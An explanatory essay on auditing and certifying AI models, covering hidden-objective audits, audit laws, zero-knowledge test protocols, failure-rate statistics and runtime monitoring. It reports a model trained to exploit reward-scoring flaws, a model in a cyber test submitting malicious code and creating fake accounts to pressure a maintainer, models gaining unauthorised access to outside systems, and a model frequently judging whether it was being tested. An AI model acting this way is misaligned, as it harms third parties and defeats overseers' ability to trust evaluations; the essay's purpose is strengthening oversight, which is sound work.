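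Most of the flaws that worry auditors are accidents of training that nobody has used cryptography to hide, so inspection has a better chance of finding them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

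This result supports Casper and colleagues, although four teams make a small experiment. The training data also contained documents that described the scoring system's flaws, so part of the success came from reading the data rather than examining the weights. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is.

With the tools of late 2026, an auditor who has the weights can search for harmful behaviour far more efficiently than a customer can, bring out abilities that a model's training has suppressed, and look for internal activity linked to a particular concept, such as deception. If the auditor finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave, that prompt is what cryptographers call a witness, because anyone with the model can run it again. A failed search shows only that the auditor looked and found nothing, since nobody can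 yet deduce from a large model's weights that it will never behave in a certain way.

### What the law requires

Laws are beginning to make some of this compulsory, though only one of the four below requires a regular outside audit:

| Law | Outside audit | Other duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every year, starting in 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | From January 2027, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
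| California, SB 53 | Not required | Since January 2026, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| European Union, AI Act | Not required by the Act itself | Test the most capable models and reduce the risks they pose |

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any American state. The audit is yearly, which is much less than the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want. Anthropic published two risk reports within six months in 2026, and the models covered had changed between the first report and the second.

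California does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but a large developer that releases a new model must disclose how far they took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. The disclosure lets readers distinguish a company that used outside evaluators from one that checked its own work. It does not fully meet the demand by Casper and colleagues that every audit disclose what access the auditors had.

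The European Union goes further in a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Developers who sign the voluntary code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power to evaluate a general-purpose model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

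## Whether a passed test says how the model will behave in use

An auditor tests a model on some requests, and the public later sends it different ones. A zero-knowledge proof, a protected chip or a team of inspectors can establish how the model did on the auditor's requests, but the result may not hold for the public's requests. For example, an auditor can test an insurer's model only on existing claims, but the insurer's customers care about the claims they will file next year.

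### A score and the property behind it

Luck and colleagues state the difference with two definitions. Let h be the model and S a set of questions with known answers. A predicate f is a check with a yes-or-no result, for example:

f(h, S) = 1 if h gets at most 5% of the questions in S wrong.

Anyone with the weights can compute f, so a developer can prove the result in zero knowledge. Now let D be the distribution of requests in use, meaning how likely each possible request is. The property that people want is

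F(h) = 1 if Pr[f(h, S′) = 1] > p,

where S′ is a fresh set drawn at random from D and p is the probability of passing that the auditor requires. F is about the sets the auditor might have drawn, while f is about the one set it used.

A zero-knowledge proof's soundness protects only f, because the proved statement is about one particular test set S. Luck and colleagues show that a model certified at over 99% accuracy can score under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution if its developer knew the test beforehand. The proof is still valid in that case, and customers do get the committed model.

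The team checked nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Many of the papers do not specify whether the developer must commit to a model before seeing the audit set. Several suggest using a public dataset, which the developer has presumably seen, and any certificate based on a well-known benchmark has the same problem.

### Commit, draw, prove

The remedy is a matter of order:

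1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The auditor draws n questions at random from D and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the pass mark on those questions.

Suppose the committed model gets 9% of all requests wrong. Each question the auditor draws then has a 9% chance of being one of those requests, and the developer can't change that because the model is already fixed. In a draw of 10,000 questions, the model should get about 900 wrong, so if the pass mark allows 700 errors, it would almost certainly fail. This reasoning fails if the developer sees the questions before committing to a model, because the developer can then choose one whose mistakes all lie outside the audit set.

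A developer might try to publish a commitment without settling on a model, then pick one to suit the questions. To rule this out, Luck and colleagues imagine rewinding the audit and drawing a second set of questions. If the developer used a different model the second time, it would have found two models that fit the same commitment, which is infeasible if the commitment is binding.

The guarantee is approximate, because a finite sample never matches the distribution exactly. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, it sets the pass mark at t + δ. A model whose true error rate is at most t then wrongly fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and a model whose rate is above t + 2δ wrongly passes with at most the same probability. With 10,000 questions and δ = 2%, both probabilities are below 1 in 1,000. Halving δ to 1% with the same bound takes 40,000 questions. So an auditor who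 wants at most 5% errors and asks 40,000 questions should pass any model that gets up to 6% wrong, and can be confident that a model that passes has a true error rate of at most 7%.

Most existing proof systems need no new cryptography for this. Luck and colleagues show that an older scheme for decision trees fits into step 3 unchanged, and zkLLMPoT, the October 2026 system for testing committed language models, already uses the right order. The remedy does not work for proofs of differentially private training, because the developer supplies the data the claim is about. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in a dataset could sign their own record, but they leave the details to later work.

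### Keeping the questions fresh

Step 2 reveals the questions to the developer, so the auditor has to retire them afterwards. The auditor also has to count each developer's attempts. If each audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a bad model, a developer that submits 100 bad models has nearly a 10% chance of getting one through. If the auditor publishes only the passes, outsiders can't tell how many attempts a developer made.

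A leak is harder to deal with, because if somebody at the auditor's office shows the developer the questions before it commits, the certificate looks exactly like an honest one. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the protocol, but the public has to take that on trust. One precaution is to use questions that do not yet exist when the developer commits, such as requests that customers send during the following week.

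Auditors can reuse test questions if the developer never sees them. Luck and colleagues mention secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result from data they keep secret from each other. The secure hardware in Google's pilot does the same job with less computation. Even then, the developer learns a little about the hidden questions from each published score, so a developer that can submit hundreds of versions and see every score can gradually fit a model to those questions.

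### How many trials a safety claim needs

A safety auditor often wants a claim about rare failures, such as replies that help someone make poison. The simplest test is to run n fresh trials and require that none fail.

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when qn is about 3. So if no trial fails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

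| Trials without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day, at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column is for a service with a billion users who each send one request a day. The true number of failures could be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

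Proving 3 million trials of 1,024 tokens each would take about 7,800 GPU-hours at FlashProve's 110 tokens a second. This would cost about $31,000 at the $4 an hour assumed earlier, an amount a large developer could easily afford. Checking the proofs would take one 24-thread machine about a month. For 3 billion trials, the proving alone would cost about $31 million.

Asking for proofs of only some answers would reduce the work but weaken the bound, because the developer could have falsified any answer it did not have to prove. Proving a random tenth of 3 million answers gives the same bound as a test with 300,000 questions.

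Writing the questions and marking the replies would probably be harder than producing the proofs. The three million trials must be independent, and rewording the same few thousand questions would not make them so. If a person took a minute to judge each reply, the marking would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic marker is much faster but makes mistakes. If it misses one failure in five, three million trials with no detected failures support a bound on the failure rate of only 1.25 in a million.

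A zero-failure test can also reject an honest developer's model that meets the required bound. A model that fails once in 10 million requests fails a tenth as often as a 1-in-a-million bound allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials and being refused a certificate. An auditor could reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and running more trials, provided it sets the rule in advance.

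Finally, the bound applies only to the average failure rate across all users. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every user gets one bad reply in a thousand, or that the model always fails for the one user in a thousand who writes in Welsh. To establish the same bound for Welsh-language users with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 3,000 trials in Welsh, and as many for every other group it wanted to protect.

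### What a random draw leaves out

All of this assumes that the auditor can draw requests from D. Nobody has a list of next year's requests, so the auditor uses past or invented ones and hopes that they are similar enough. In four situations, there is good reason to think they are not.

Attackers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, so tests on random prompts can miss what they will find. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random trials have about a 3 in a million chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time and post it online for others. In December 2025, the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time needed to find a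 "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The time a skilled team needs is more informative about attackers than a failure rate, but it is not a guarantee, because the next team may be more skilled. A guarantee would require a proof that covers every input, which nobody can produce for a large language model.

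An agent that works for hours writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. Its later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so an auditor cannot sample them in advance as separate questions. Each whole run is one trial, and auditors can conduct far fewer runs than single-question tests.

In a test in the summer of 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts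 to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

A certificate stating how many times the model retrieved the data would have been accurate but left all this out. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 7%. Proving long runs would also take more computation per token. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system, points out that attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, is a small part of the work at FlashProve's 1,024 tokens. Its share grows as the text gets longer.

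**Changes after certification.** A commitment to the weights does not detect a new system prompt (the standing instructions a provider puts before each conversation), a new tool or a weaker filter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which the same weights could not have done in a properly sealed simulation.

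The developer could commit to the whole configuration, including prompts, tools and filters. Any change would then produce a new hash, and the auditor could decide whether a new test was needed. The auditor would have to make this decision every day if the provider adjusted its filters that often.

**Recognising a test.** The statistics also fail if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes it hard to assume that the results reflect the model's normal behaviour, though it does not show that they were misleading, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave normally.

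If an auditor drew its questions from D, no model could distinguish them from ordinary requests, because both would come from the same distribution. So if a model can reliably identify tests, the test questions differ from ordinary requests, and the auditor's bound applies only to requests that look like tests.

### Checking the model in use

An auditor can get requests from D by taking them from customers. Luck and colleagues list continuous auditing on users' data as an alternative to gathering fresh questions, and two of the nine schemes they reviewed do this. The random checks that confirm which model customers are getting can also serve as this kind of audit if the auditor grades the replies.

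Choosing which replies to check only after the model has answered deals well with the risk that the model recognizes a test, because nothing in the request can reveal the check. The sample also reflects changes in what people ask and the effects of new prompts and filters. However, the auditor must either read customers' private conversations or use a program that marks them inside secure hardware.

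Suppose the auditor checks one reply in a thousand, chosen at random. About 3,000 failures must occur before the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and the failure rate determines how long that takes. If a bad update makes 1% of replies harmful, a service with a billion requests a day reaches 3,000 failures in under half a minute. If one reply in a million is harmful, it takes three days. Random checking therefore suits failures that do limited harm each time, such as wrongly refused insurance claims, for which the company can later pay compensation. It is a poor defence against someone who needs a single working recipe for a nerve agent, because the auditor has a 99.9% chance of not checking that reply.

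Developers also monitor agents, usually with other AI models that check every action instead of a sample and can block an action before it does harm. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) treats monitoring as a separate part of oversight, alongside audits before release and investigations after an incident. A monitor could in principle have stopped the fake accounts in AISI's test. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A certificate that relies on a monitor therefore needs evidence that the monitor still works on the current model.

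### What an insider can find

An auditor inside the company can search the records for the kind of event it is worried about, instead of sampling at random. Anthropic's search for the internet incidents shows how much difference this makes.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed some. The missing records turned up in August, while the company was preparing records to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

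If each incident appears in a single record, a random sample of 3 million of the 481 million records would have had about a 2.5% chance of including any of the four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would have had to read more than half the records.

An outside auditor would also want to examine the search's weaknesses. Anthropic ran the search itself and used Claude to review Claude's behaviour. The initial scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a harmful action taken entirely on the company's own machines. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company noticed it only about seven months later, when it had to prepare records for somebody else.

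An auditor with inside access can also deal better with a model that recognizes when it is being tested, because the company's records cover both tests and ordinary use. The auditor can compare how the model behaves in each, or test it on real customer requests instead of invented ones. Access to the weights also helps the auditor look for dangerous prompts before attackers find them.

An insider alone is least effective at catching changes made after certification. An auditor at the company may hear about a planned change and ask for a new test, but a provider can alter a system prompt in minutes, and an auditor who visits once a year will see only the version in use that week. A commitment to the whole configuration and random checks of replies would together detect such a change without relying on anyone to report it.
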